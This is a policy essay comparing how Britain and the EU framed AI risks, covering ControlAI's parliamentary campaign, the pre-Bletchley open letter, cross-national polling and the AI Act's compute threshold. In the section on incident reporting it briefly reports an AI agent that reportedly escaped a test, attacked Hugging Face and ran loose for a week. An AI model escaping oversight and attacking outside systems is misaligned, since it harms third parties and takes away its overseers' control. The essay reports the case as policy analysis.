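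The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gets most of its funding from public research money. David Leslie wrote its *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019) for public bodies, and the government adopted it as guidance. Leslie was concerned with discrimination, invasions of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain or challenge. He proposed good practice at every stage of a project rather than new law. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the institute to prioritise defence and national security.

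Demos, a think tank funded by grants and commissions from foundations, companies and public bodies, prioritised the damage to democracy. In *Epistemic Security 2029* (2025), Elizabeth Seger and two colleagues argued that the government should protect the supply of reliable information, including local news, as a matter of security. Seger had previously worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the two camps overlapped somewhat.

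ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, set out its position in *Taking control* in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. Miotti put human extinction first and traced the danger to "scaling", or building ever larger and more autonomous models. Miotti wanted governments to ban the training of any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT. Only an international consortium working in a secure facility could exceed this limit. Companies training large models below it would first have to show that the models were safe, and regulators would regularly practise switching AI systems off.

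These proposals are drastic. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times ControlAI's cap, and it regulates such models instead of banning them. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which was already on sale, at about twenty times the cap.

Miotti also criticised the kind of testing that AISI would soon do. He argued that testers would need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody has, and that companies could carry on until someone proved a model was dangerous. He thought an adequate summit would at least acknowledge that continued frontier development poses an extinction risk and agree in principle to limit it. The Bletchley delegates did neither, so the summit failed by ControlAI's standard.

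### The letter before Bletchley

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the event was "a missed opportunity". The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaign on the control of data and on digital rights. Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and union federations from the United States and Europe signed it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

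The signatories objected to the summit's guest list and agenda, calling it "a closed door event" that was too concerned with remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They were more worried about people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender because of their postcode. Margrethe Vestager had made the same point about mortgages and postal codes in June. The signatories wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not ask ministers to ignore catastrophes.

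The government came closest to an official answer a day later, when it updated an account of its consultations. The account, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes 24 events and a "truly inclusive public dialogue" with six partner organisations, including the Royal Society, the Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association. None of the six was a union or a rights group. Officials did not mention the letter, but they recorded that participants had raised bias, discrimination and job losses, and they promised that AISI would study bias and disinformation as well as cyberattacks and biological risks.

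Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit, said he was inviting so few people because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He planned to divide the places roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. The UK government named the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Turing Institute among the confirmed guests, so the summit included people who cared about everyday harms. Others could attend the AI Fringe, a series of events in London that covered more than frontier models, but the governments were agreeing on their declaration elsewhere.

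### Do extreme risks crowd out present harms?

Ministers have limited time, few specialists and little room in the parliamentary timetable for new laws. If superintelligence takes up most of these, people harmed by faulty algorithms today may lose out, even if nobody intends it. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group made this argument when the letter came out, saying that while the summit discussed apocalyptic risks, British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale".

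The best experimental evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports experiments in which 10,800 people in Britain and the United States saw different news headlines about AI and then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence that talk of extinction does not distract voters, at least in the short term, but weaker evidence about ministers, who have to divide up a budget.

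The British government's decisions give mixed evidence on whether fear of extinction crowded out work on everyday harms. It did not displace a law on those harms, since ministers had never planned one, and the taskforce's money had not come from work on discrimination. But in September 2023, as the taskforce was announcing its advisers, the government quietly disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it had created to study the everyday effects of AI. The board's former interim chair, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, signed the open letter. The board's closure and AISI's later withdrawal from work on bias look like crowding out. However, the ministers who narrowed AISI's remit had stopped talking about extinction, and concern about security can displace other subjects without any fear of extinction.

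The dispute would matter less if the same tools worked for both kinds of harm, and incident reporting comes closest to doing that. A duty to report serious failures could cover both a benefits system that wrongly cuts off thousands of families and an AI agent that escapes from a test. OpenAI disclosed such an escape in July 2026, after one of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, the agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI noticed.

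Testing before release works for fewer kinds of risk. A laboratory can check whether a model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, but not whether an employer will later use the model in a way that rejects older applicants, because that depends on the employer's data and instructions. Liability works better against discrimination than against catastrophes. A rejected applicant can sue, and the prospect of many such claims gives a company a reason to be careful. But a company that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt after paying for a tiny part of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less.

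A government that cares about both kinds of harm therefore has to fund some separate tools for each. This is possible. The EU put rules for hiring software and for the most capable models in the same law, though it has since postponed the hiring rules.

### AlgorithmWatch's answer

The German debate produced a more philosophical version of the crowding-out argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they took both the short-term and long-term risks of highly powerful AI seriously. They objected to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) the sole focus of policy.

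One of their complaints is that people talk about AGI as if it were inevitable. If everyone assumes that it will be built, they ask only how to make it safe, not whether to build it or what the data centres will do to the local water supply. This is a fair criticism of some developers, but it doesn't apply to ControlAI, which also thinks that building superintelligence is a choice and wants governments to forbid it.

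Loi and colleagues are more concerned with longtermist calculations, in which even a small chance of extinction can outweigh any harm to people now. They object that such a probability is an expert's personal judgement, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials. They also think the calculation cannot account for rights, because a right holds even when violating it would greatly benefit someone else. They say that work on present risks and work on future risks could in principle support each other, but argue that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while one side uses a method that always puts extinction first.

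That conclusion is too strong, because people can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. A 1 per cent chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, without counting future generations. The 1 per cent would still be a guess, so the objection about false precision still applies. But the people at risk already exist, and AlgorithmWatch would presumably defend their right to life.

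Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster. Human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a catastrophe. They acknowledge that more empirical research is needed to show how common and serious this bias is.

British and German campaigners for digital rights differed less than their governments did. The German campaigners' remedies include tools for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, and investigations of discrimination and of the working conditions of people who train AI. They also studied chatbots during elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. The Ada Lovelace Institute or most signatories of the British letter could have proposed much the same programme.

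### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

In late 2024 ControlAI began contacting British parliamentarians, none of whom it knew, and asking to brief them about the risk of extinction from AI. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported it. The number had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and made up about one in fifteen members of the two Houses.

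About three members of staff did this work, in more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Two members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, and they recommend giving it more money, so their judgement of its success needs some caution. They also compare ControlAI, which has not yet changed the law, with Friends of the Earth, an environmental group. Friends of the Earth persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law and got the law within three and a half years.

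The statement that parliamentarians signed is also milder than the campaign's own view. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* reports that scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but someone could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. The statement itself claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Luciana Berger, a peer who helps to lead the campaign, calls the threat existential, but she told Kamal Ahmed that success would also mean serious investment in British AI.

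After collecting signatures, supporters sought legislation. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that a peer opened a Lords debate on superintelligence in January 2026 by denying being a "Luddite" and praising a government scheme that Meta was helping to fund. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 12 October, ministers announced that they would explore changes to the same bill. By then, they also had a series of real incidents to respond to.

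On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, though Figueiredo reported that it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

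Rights campaigners were asking for legislation in the same week. Parliament's joint committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). By September 2026, both camps therefore wanted a binding law, which the government had not delivered.

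### Why rights groups had less access in 2023

Many people in Britain thought about AI as the European Parliament did, so a shortage of them cannot explain why Britain came to frame the risks differently. A better explanation would address why Sunak's government gave them less attention.

The government probably listened to some groups more than others in large part because of the remedies they proposed. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted new legal duties, which ministers had just decided against, while the Tony Blair Institute wanted a laboratory, which the government could set up without a vote in Parliament. ControlAI shared the government's concern about superintelligence but did not get the binding cap on computing power it wanted, which fits this explanation. Ministers also took only some of the advice of the researchers they did listen to. *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose lead author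 was from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had recommended binding rules as well as tests, and the government adopted only the tests.

Rights groups also had no British bill to amend. Amnesty International (2023) criticised the Bletchley summit while campaigning in Brussels, as part of a coalition led by the European Digital Rights network, for an AI law that would protect migrants among others. It could propose changes to particular articles of that law and seek support from members of the European Parliament, but in London it could only ask for a different agenda. ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression, complained in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that the government had already taken a position on how to govern AI, and that this position was not based on human rights.

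Party politics may have played a part too. A Conservative prime minister had little reason to give unions a prominent place at the summit, since most of the largest ones fund the Labour Party. But Labour did not put the unions' concerns at the centre of frontier AI policy after it took office in 2024, and a Labour minister ended AISI's work on bias.

Later records suggest that companies had better access to ministers than campaigners did, whatever harm the campaigners warned about. lgonza counted ministers' declared meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry had nearly nine times as many meetings as everyone else combined. Google and DeepMind had 37, while all the non-industry organisations together had 28. ControlAI had none there, though it briefed the prime minister's office. These figures cover Labour's time in office and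 don't show whom Sunak's ministers met in 2023, but they make it doubtful that warning about extinction was enough to get a campaigner a meeting with a minister.

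## Do the British and continental publics see AI differently?

British people are more uneasy about AI than most of their continental neighbours, but there is no good evidence that more of them expect it to wipe out humanity. They worry mainly about jobs, and they want regulation even more than Germans do. If Sunak had been following public opinion in 2023, he would more likely have introduced a bill on AI at work than organised a summit on frontier models.

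### The shared surveys

Three polling organisations have put the same questions to people in Britain and several EU countries. Ipsos (2023) asked 22,816 adults under 75 in 31 countries, including 1,002 Britons, whether products and services that use AI made them nervous. It conducted the interviews, nearly all online, between 26 May and 9 June 2023, in the middle of the British turn.

Pew Research Center, an American institute that takes no policy positions, surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. It interviewed people by telephone in Britain and seven of the nine EU countries it covered, and face to face in Hungary and Poland (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Interviewers asked how the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel, and offered three answers: more excited than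 concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2025).

YouGov, a British online polling company, surveyed nine Western countries in August 2025 and asked further questions between September and December. Together the surveys covered almost 25,000 people in 12 countries. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI, big tech*, a research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues, reports the results. A typical national sample had about 1,000 adults; the German one in September had 1,001, according to YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025).

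The table shows percentages of adults. Where the published analysis gives no exact figure for a country, the table shows the range the figure must fall within.

| Answer | Britain | Germany | France | Italy | Spain | Lowest and highest in the EU countries surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous (Ipsos, May–June 2023) | 65 | 46 | 52 | 50 | 51 | 38 (Poland), 62 (Ireland) |
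| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, early 2025) | 39 | 29 | 35 | 50 | 39 | 29 (Germany), 50 (Italy) |
| Risks of AI outweigh benefits (English and colleagues, August 2025) | 31 | 24 | 27 | 22 | 18 | 14 (Denmark), 27 (France) |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (same survey) | 9–16 | 9–16 | 9–16 | 9–16 | 9–16 | 9–16 |
| Regulate even if it slows AI down (English and colleagues, late 2025) | 78 | 59 | 59–73 | 59–73 | 73 | 55 (Romania), 73 (Spain) |
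| Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, early 2025) | 57 | 70 | 47 | 37 | 55 | 22 (Greece), 70 (Germany) |

A sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small gaps in the table mean little.

### How nervous are the British?

In the Ipsos survey, no EU country except Ireland came within ten points of Britain. The British figure has barely changed since. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) puts it at 62 per cent, against an average of 50 per cent across 32 countries. It also finds that only 29 per cent of Britons are excited by AI products, against an average of 51 per cent.

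Another pollster, Mandate, questioned nearly 14,000 people in Britain, the United States and seven continental countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, published in September 2026, reports that 46 per cent of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35 per cent on the continent. But in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent gave a neutral answer about AI's merits or said they did not know.

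Pew's survey shows almost no gap between Britain and the continent. The British figure of 39 per cent is two points above the simple average for the nine EU countries surveyed, and Italians and Greeks were clearly more concerned than Britons. Italy and Germany were 21 points apart, so it makes little sense to speak of one continental attitude.

Part of the disagreement comes from the questions. Someone who feels both nervous and excited counts as nervous in the Ipsos survey, but could tell Pew's interviewers that the two feelings were about equal, as 46 per cent of Britons did. How pollsters find people may matter too. Italians were the most concerned Europeans in Pew's survey, yet when YouGov asked whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, 36 per cent of Italians said yes and 22 per cent said the reverse. People who sign up for online panels are probably more comfortable with technology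 than the average person who answers the phone, and the difference may be larger in a country with many older people who are rarely online. That is a guess, but it would fit the Italian results.

Language seems to matter more than EU membership. The six countries most nervous about AI in the 2023 Ipsos survey were Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Ireland. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* finds the same pattern with different questions. In Britain, 25 per cent of people viewed AI positively and nearly 40 per cent negatively, while in Spain 37 per cent viewed it positively and 21 per cent negatively.

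Translation could explain some of this pattern, because people in the six English-speaking countries answered the questions in English while everyone else answered a translation. "Nervous" may sound milder in English than its equivalent does in Polish. But translation is unlikely to explain all of it, since the English-speaking countries were also gloomier about whether AI would create or destroy jobs, which is a simple question in any language. Social Europe suggests that the continent is calmer because it is not a leader in building frontier models and has not yet seen job losses from AI. But Ireland and New Zealand are not leaders either, and people there are about as nervous as the British. The English-language news and social media that all six countries share may be a better explanation, although none of these surveys tested it.

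Differences within countries can be larger than the difference between Britain and the continent. In the Netherlands, 42 per cent of men but 22 per cent of women thought AI would be good for the economy, according to English and colleagues. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a study of more than 11,000 adults in Britain and seven continental countries, which found very similar divisions of opinion in all eight.

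### Who expects extinction?

In August 2025 YouGov asked people in nine countries to choose, from a list of possible disasters, up to three that were most likely to cause human extinction. Between 9 and 16 per cent in each country chose robots or AI. The average was 13 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for bees dying out and 61 per cent for nuclear war. Britain's figure was therefore within seven points of every other country's in the survey.

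In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) of Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to name three likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. They gave no list of answers, since a list can suggest ideas to people. After adjusting the sample to match the British population, they estimated that 9 per cent of adults would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. They note that when the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam asked Dutch people a similar question, 11 per cent named AI. The Dutch sample was much smaller, so the two figures are best treated as equal.

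The only unprompted comparison between Britain and a continental country is with the Netherlands, and it shows no sign that Britons are unusually afraid of extinction.

Neither method measures how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who believes AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone will leave it out of their answer if three other dangers seem worse, and someone who thinks humanity is in no danger may still name it. In early 2022, YouGov found that 47 per cent of British adults thought human extinction was more than 1,000 years away or would never happen.

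Far more people express concern when asked directly. In December 2025, 75 per cent of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, most of them "somewhat" concerned. Campaigners can truthfully quote this figure, but it is easy to say one is somewhat concerned about something a pollster has just described. Elsey and Moss suggest two other reasons why fewer people mention AI unprompted. People may never have considered the threat but find it plausible once somebody raises it, or they may already believe in it but fear looking silly.

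### Which harms come first?

No survey covering both Britain and the continent asked people to rank discrimination, unemployment, weapons and loss of control against one another. The nearest substitute is to compare their answers about different areas of life, which suggests that Britons worry most about jobs. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 66 per cent of Britons expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, the joint highest of the nine countries with Australia. The lowest figure was 45 per cent, so pessimism was widespread in Western Europe too.

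People disagreed more about what AI had already done. YouGov subtracted the share who saw a bad effect on job security from the share who saw a good one. The result was minus 56 in Britain, while one of Italy and Spain had plus 6 and the other plus 10. Britons were also the most negative about AI's effect on creative culture, at minus 25, compared with plus 30 among Spaniards. Yet in every country at least two-thirds of workers said they were not worried about their own current job.

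AI's effect on news was another common complaint. English and colleagues report that 57 per cent of Britons thought AI had been bad for news and the media, as did 51 per cent of Germans, 47 per cent of French people and 42 per cent of Italians. Few people thought it had been good for democracy: 6 per cent in Britain and no more than 16 per cent in any country surveyed. The same respondents were often pleased with AI's effect on medicine, which 61 per cent of Germans thought was good.

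These worries are closer to those of the unions and rights groups who wrote to Sunak before Bletchley than to those in his speech. In 2026, Ipsos found that only 38 per cent of Britons trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, against an average of 55 per cent across 32 countries. Even in the weeks when extinction was in the news, only 17 per cent of Britons thought first of an apocalypse when they heard about AI, while 52 per cent thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society (YouGov, 2023).

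### Who wants regulation?

YouGov asked people whether governments should "put effective regulations in place" even at the cost of slower progress in AI, or whether new technology should develop freely, even with less regulation. In Britain 78 per cent chose regulation and 8 per cent chose free development, the most lopsided result that English and colleagues report. In seven EU countries, between 55 and 73 per cent chose regulation, according to YouGov's *European Political Monthly*.

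The question makes regulation easy to support, because few people will object to rules that the pollster has called "effective". The answers also don't show what people want the rules to do. Someone worried about losing their job and someone worried about superintelligence would both choose the first statement. But the wording favoured regulation equally in every country, so comparing countries is more useful than looking at the totals.

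Germany's 59 per cent is surprising, since German judges and legislators did so much to create Europe's data protection tradition. Germans may have felt that the EU was already dealing with the problem through its AI Act, which had no British equivalent. Pew's figures fit this explanation, with 70 per cent of Germans trusting their own country to regulate AI effectively and 71 per cent trusting the EU. But only 22 per cent of Greeks trusted their own country and 38 per cent trusted the EU, so living under the AI Act is not enough to reassure people.

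Britons trusted the EU to regulate AI (56 per cent) about as much as they trusted Britain (57 per cent), and much more than they trusted the United States (37 per cent). In a YouGov poll, 75 per cent of Britons wanted their government to enforce rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying President Trump, while 9 per cent preferred a lighter approach. Majorities in Germany (64 per cent), France and Italy (both 53 per cent) also favoured enforcement.

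British support for AI rules predated the British turn. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports a November 2022 survey of more than 4,000 British adults. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62 per cent chose laws and regulations. No continental survey at the time included that question in the same form, so the figure cannot show whether Britain was different. It does show that there was public support for a law when Sunak argued against rushing to regulate.

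Comparing surveys from single countries can be badly misleading. In June 2026, 38 per cent of British adults said AI brought more risks than benefits and 13 per cent said it brought more benefits (ONS, 2026). Ten months earlier, YouGov had put those figures at 31 and 28 per cent. Opinion may have soured a little, but most of the difference probably comes from the questions and the samples. Comparing the ONS figure of 13 per cent with YouGov's 35 per cent for Germany would suggest that Germans were almost three times as likely as Britons to see more benefits, but YouGov's own British figure was 28 per cent. The same problem arises with the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, which no longer routinely include Britain.

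### Could public opinion have caused the British turn?

YouGov has asked Britons about the causes of human extinction since 2016, when 5 per cent chose AI. The figure was 7 per cent in early 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023. YouGov carried out the 2023 interviews on 31 May and 1 June, just after the extinction statement appeared and a week after Sunak had met the heads of the AI companies (Field 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). No poll shows that the fear of extinction had grown before that meeting, so the 2023 figure is not evidence that the government was responding to a sudden public fear.

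It may well have started to grow earlier. ChatGPT had been available for six months, and the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The tide is changing* (2023) reported a British government survey in which the share of people who could at least partly explain AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2023. Support for government planning against threats from robots and AI had been rising for much longer. YouGov's figures imply that it stood at 27 per cent of Britons in 2016, 44 per cent in 2022 and 64 per cent in 2023. The rise between 2016 and 2022 was almost as large as the rise over the following year, and ministers did very little in response to it.

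Public alarm was also growing in countries whose governments behaved differently from Britain's. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) reports that nervousness had risen more over the previous 18 months than any other attitude it measured, on average across 31 countries. Australians were more nervous than the British in June 2023, and Canadians and the Irish were nearly as nervous, but none of their governments put extinction at the centre of its AI policy. Ipsos had earlier asked people in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world in 2023. An average of 27 per cent thought it likely, according to the World Economic Forum (2023), and the share was much higher in India and Indonesia, neither of which became a leader in AI safety.

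Sunak did have the public in mind when he responded to the extinction statement, saying he wanted people to be reassured. But he was trying to calm a worry that the statement had caused, and no minister or adviser has said that polls led to the summit. Voters were unlikely to reward him for holding it. Even in June 2026, after far more dramatic news about AI, people most often told the statistics office that the important issues were the cost of living (88 per cent), the National Health Service (78) and the economy (70). AI ranks higher when pollsters ask about the future. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years.

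The public is more likely to have followed the news than to have led the government. Poll answers about extinction can change quickly after major events. In January 2022, 43 per cent of the 1,747 Britons questioned by YouGov (2022) chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and by June 2023 the figure was 55 per cent. The extinction statement probably had a similar effect on the figure for AI, and Hoes and Gilardi also found in experiments that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it. The effect was limited, however, as the share of Britons who expected an extinction event in their lifetime did not rise between 2022 and 2023, even though more of them named AI.

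Sunak's warnings do not seem to have had a lasting effect. In August 2025, after his speech, the summit and the founding of AISI, no more than 16 per cent of Britons chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, slightly below the 17 per cent of June 2023. The share may have risen around the time of the summit and fallen again once ministers moved on to growth. The mood on the continent did change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Ipsos data, finds that between 2022 and 2025 the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, but by only 5 in Britain. The British gain may since have disappeared, because Ipsos put the British share at 46 per cent in 2023 and 38 per cent in 2026.

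## Was the contrast overstated from the start?

The contrast was partly overstated. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament six weeks before Sunak read it out at the Royal Society. EU legislators wrote special rules for the most capable models, and British regulators kept enforcing data protection law. The two sides' vocabulary overlapped a great deal, but the gap is clearer in what each put first and what it spent money on.

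Some of the exaggeration comes from confusing how Britain and the EU regulate AI with which harms they feared most. Lawyers and officials who compare the two are mostly interested in the form of their rules. *EU and UK approaches to AI* (Niestadt, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, contrasts the EU's comprehensive framework with a more "light-touch" British approach. That difference is real, but it is weak evidence of which harms either side feared most. For example, in March 2023 British ministers worried about biased loan software but still preferred not to legislate.

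### Von der Leyen's warning

In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, von der Leyen told the Parliament not to "underestimate the very real threats" from AI, then read out the extinction statement in full. She named no other danger in that passage. She said AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. Unlike Sunak, who later told his audience not to lose sleep over losing control of AI, she offered no reassurance. She also proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Seven weeks later, the Bletchley summit backed a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a smaller version of much the same idea.

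The rest of the passage is closer to how Brussels talked about AI that spring. Just before the warning, von der Leyen praised Europe as "the global pioneer of citizen's rights in the digital world" and said that the same should be true for AI. Just after it, she said that the "number one priority" was to make AI human-centric, transparent and responsible, and thanked the Parliament for its work on the AI Act, which the Commission had designed with other harms in mind. She announced that start-ups could use the EU's supercomputers, but she did not announce a new body to test models for catastrophic dangers. The speech shows that a European leader could talk openly about extinction, but it is much weaker evidence that the fear of extinction changed what the Commission did.

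### How the AI Act came to cover the most capable models

The AI Act is better evidence of overlap. It originally had no obvious place for a model like GPT-4. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* traces the discussion of general-purpose AI back to 2021, when Slovenia was chairing the member states' talks. Both accounts can be right, because governments were discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT but added a separate class for the most powerful models only in 2023. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped to shape these provisions, so he has a reason to argue that nobody wrote them in a panic. His role also means that the organisation behind the open letter calling for a six-month pause had some influence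 on the Act.

The key provision, the European Commission's *Article 51*, classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Because capabilities are hard to measure, legislators chose to presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities, though its developer may argue that it is an exception.

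A common rule of thumb shows which training runs cross that line:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Ten thousand of the Nvidia H100 chips that developers were buying in 2023 could do this in about a month, running at 40 per cent of their top speed.

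| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta, 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Hypothetical model | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | about 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

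The figure for GPT-3's training text matches the one in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, though that guide gives it in words. GPT-3 would still count as a general-purpose model, because the Commission later set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for that class, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the upper threshold, so the figure negotiators chose in December 2023 covered the best model on the market and very few others.

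The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the class of models with systemic risk is meant to cover "the most advanced models at that point in time", which only a handful of companies were then making. This is almost the British definition of frontier AI. The threshold for the class also applies whatever the model is used for, so EU law now attributed some risk to a model's capabilities, as the British government did.

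The match isn't perfect. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so a model that discriminated on a large scale could qualify. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The size of the model and its training data come first, but the list also includes how many businesses and people in the EU use the model. The British definition did not depend on how widely a model was used.

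Under the rules negotiators agreed in December 2023, a developer whose model carries systemic risk must test it, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report incidents. But Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the developer may do the testing without an outside party, and that the duty to report "without undue delay" has no fixed deadline.

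Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, lists the dangers legislators had in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. It also covers loss of control, which it describes as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A recital helps judges interpret a law but creates no duty by itself.

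That phrase about control appears word for word in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had endorsed a month before the deal on the Act. The recital also attributes its list to "international approaches", so the negotiators probably took the wording from the declaration. If so, the recital is good evidence that the two sides shared a vocabulary by the end of 2023, but not that EU policymakers had been worrying about loss of control all along.

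Researchers close to the British debate also saw the overlap. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) named the United States, Britain and the EU together as places starting to regulate frontier AI. By then only the EU had passed a law imposing duties on developers of such models.

### Rights in British policy

The British government never stopped treating AI as a matter of rights. In the March 2023 white paper, ministers said the principle of fairness meant that AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights or discriminate unfairly. Regulators also had laws to enforce.

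On 6 October 2023, less than four weeks before the Bletchley summit, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sent a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the owner of Snapchat. It suspected that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, especially for users aged 13 to 17. Snap carried out a new assessment, and the regulator closed the case the following May. Italy's data protection authority had gone further in spring 2023 and blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks, but both regulators were applying versions of the GDPR.

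Schwab and colleagues found a similar overlap in what each side forbids. They collected bans relevant to general-purpose AI from twenty jurisdictions. In Britain, the EU, Brazil and Taiwan, all but one of the bans concerned manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. So when British authorities prohibit something to do with AI, they are usually targeting a kind of harm that also concerns EU legislators.

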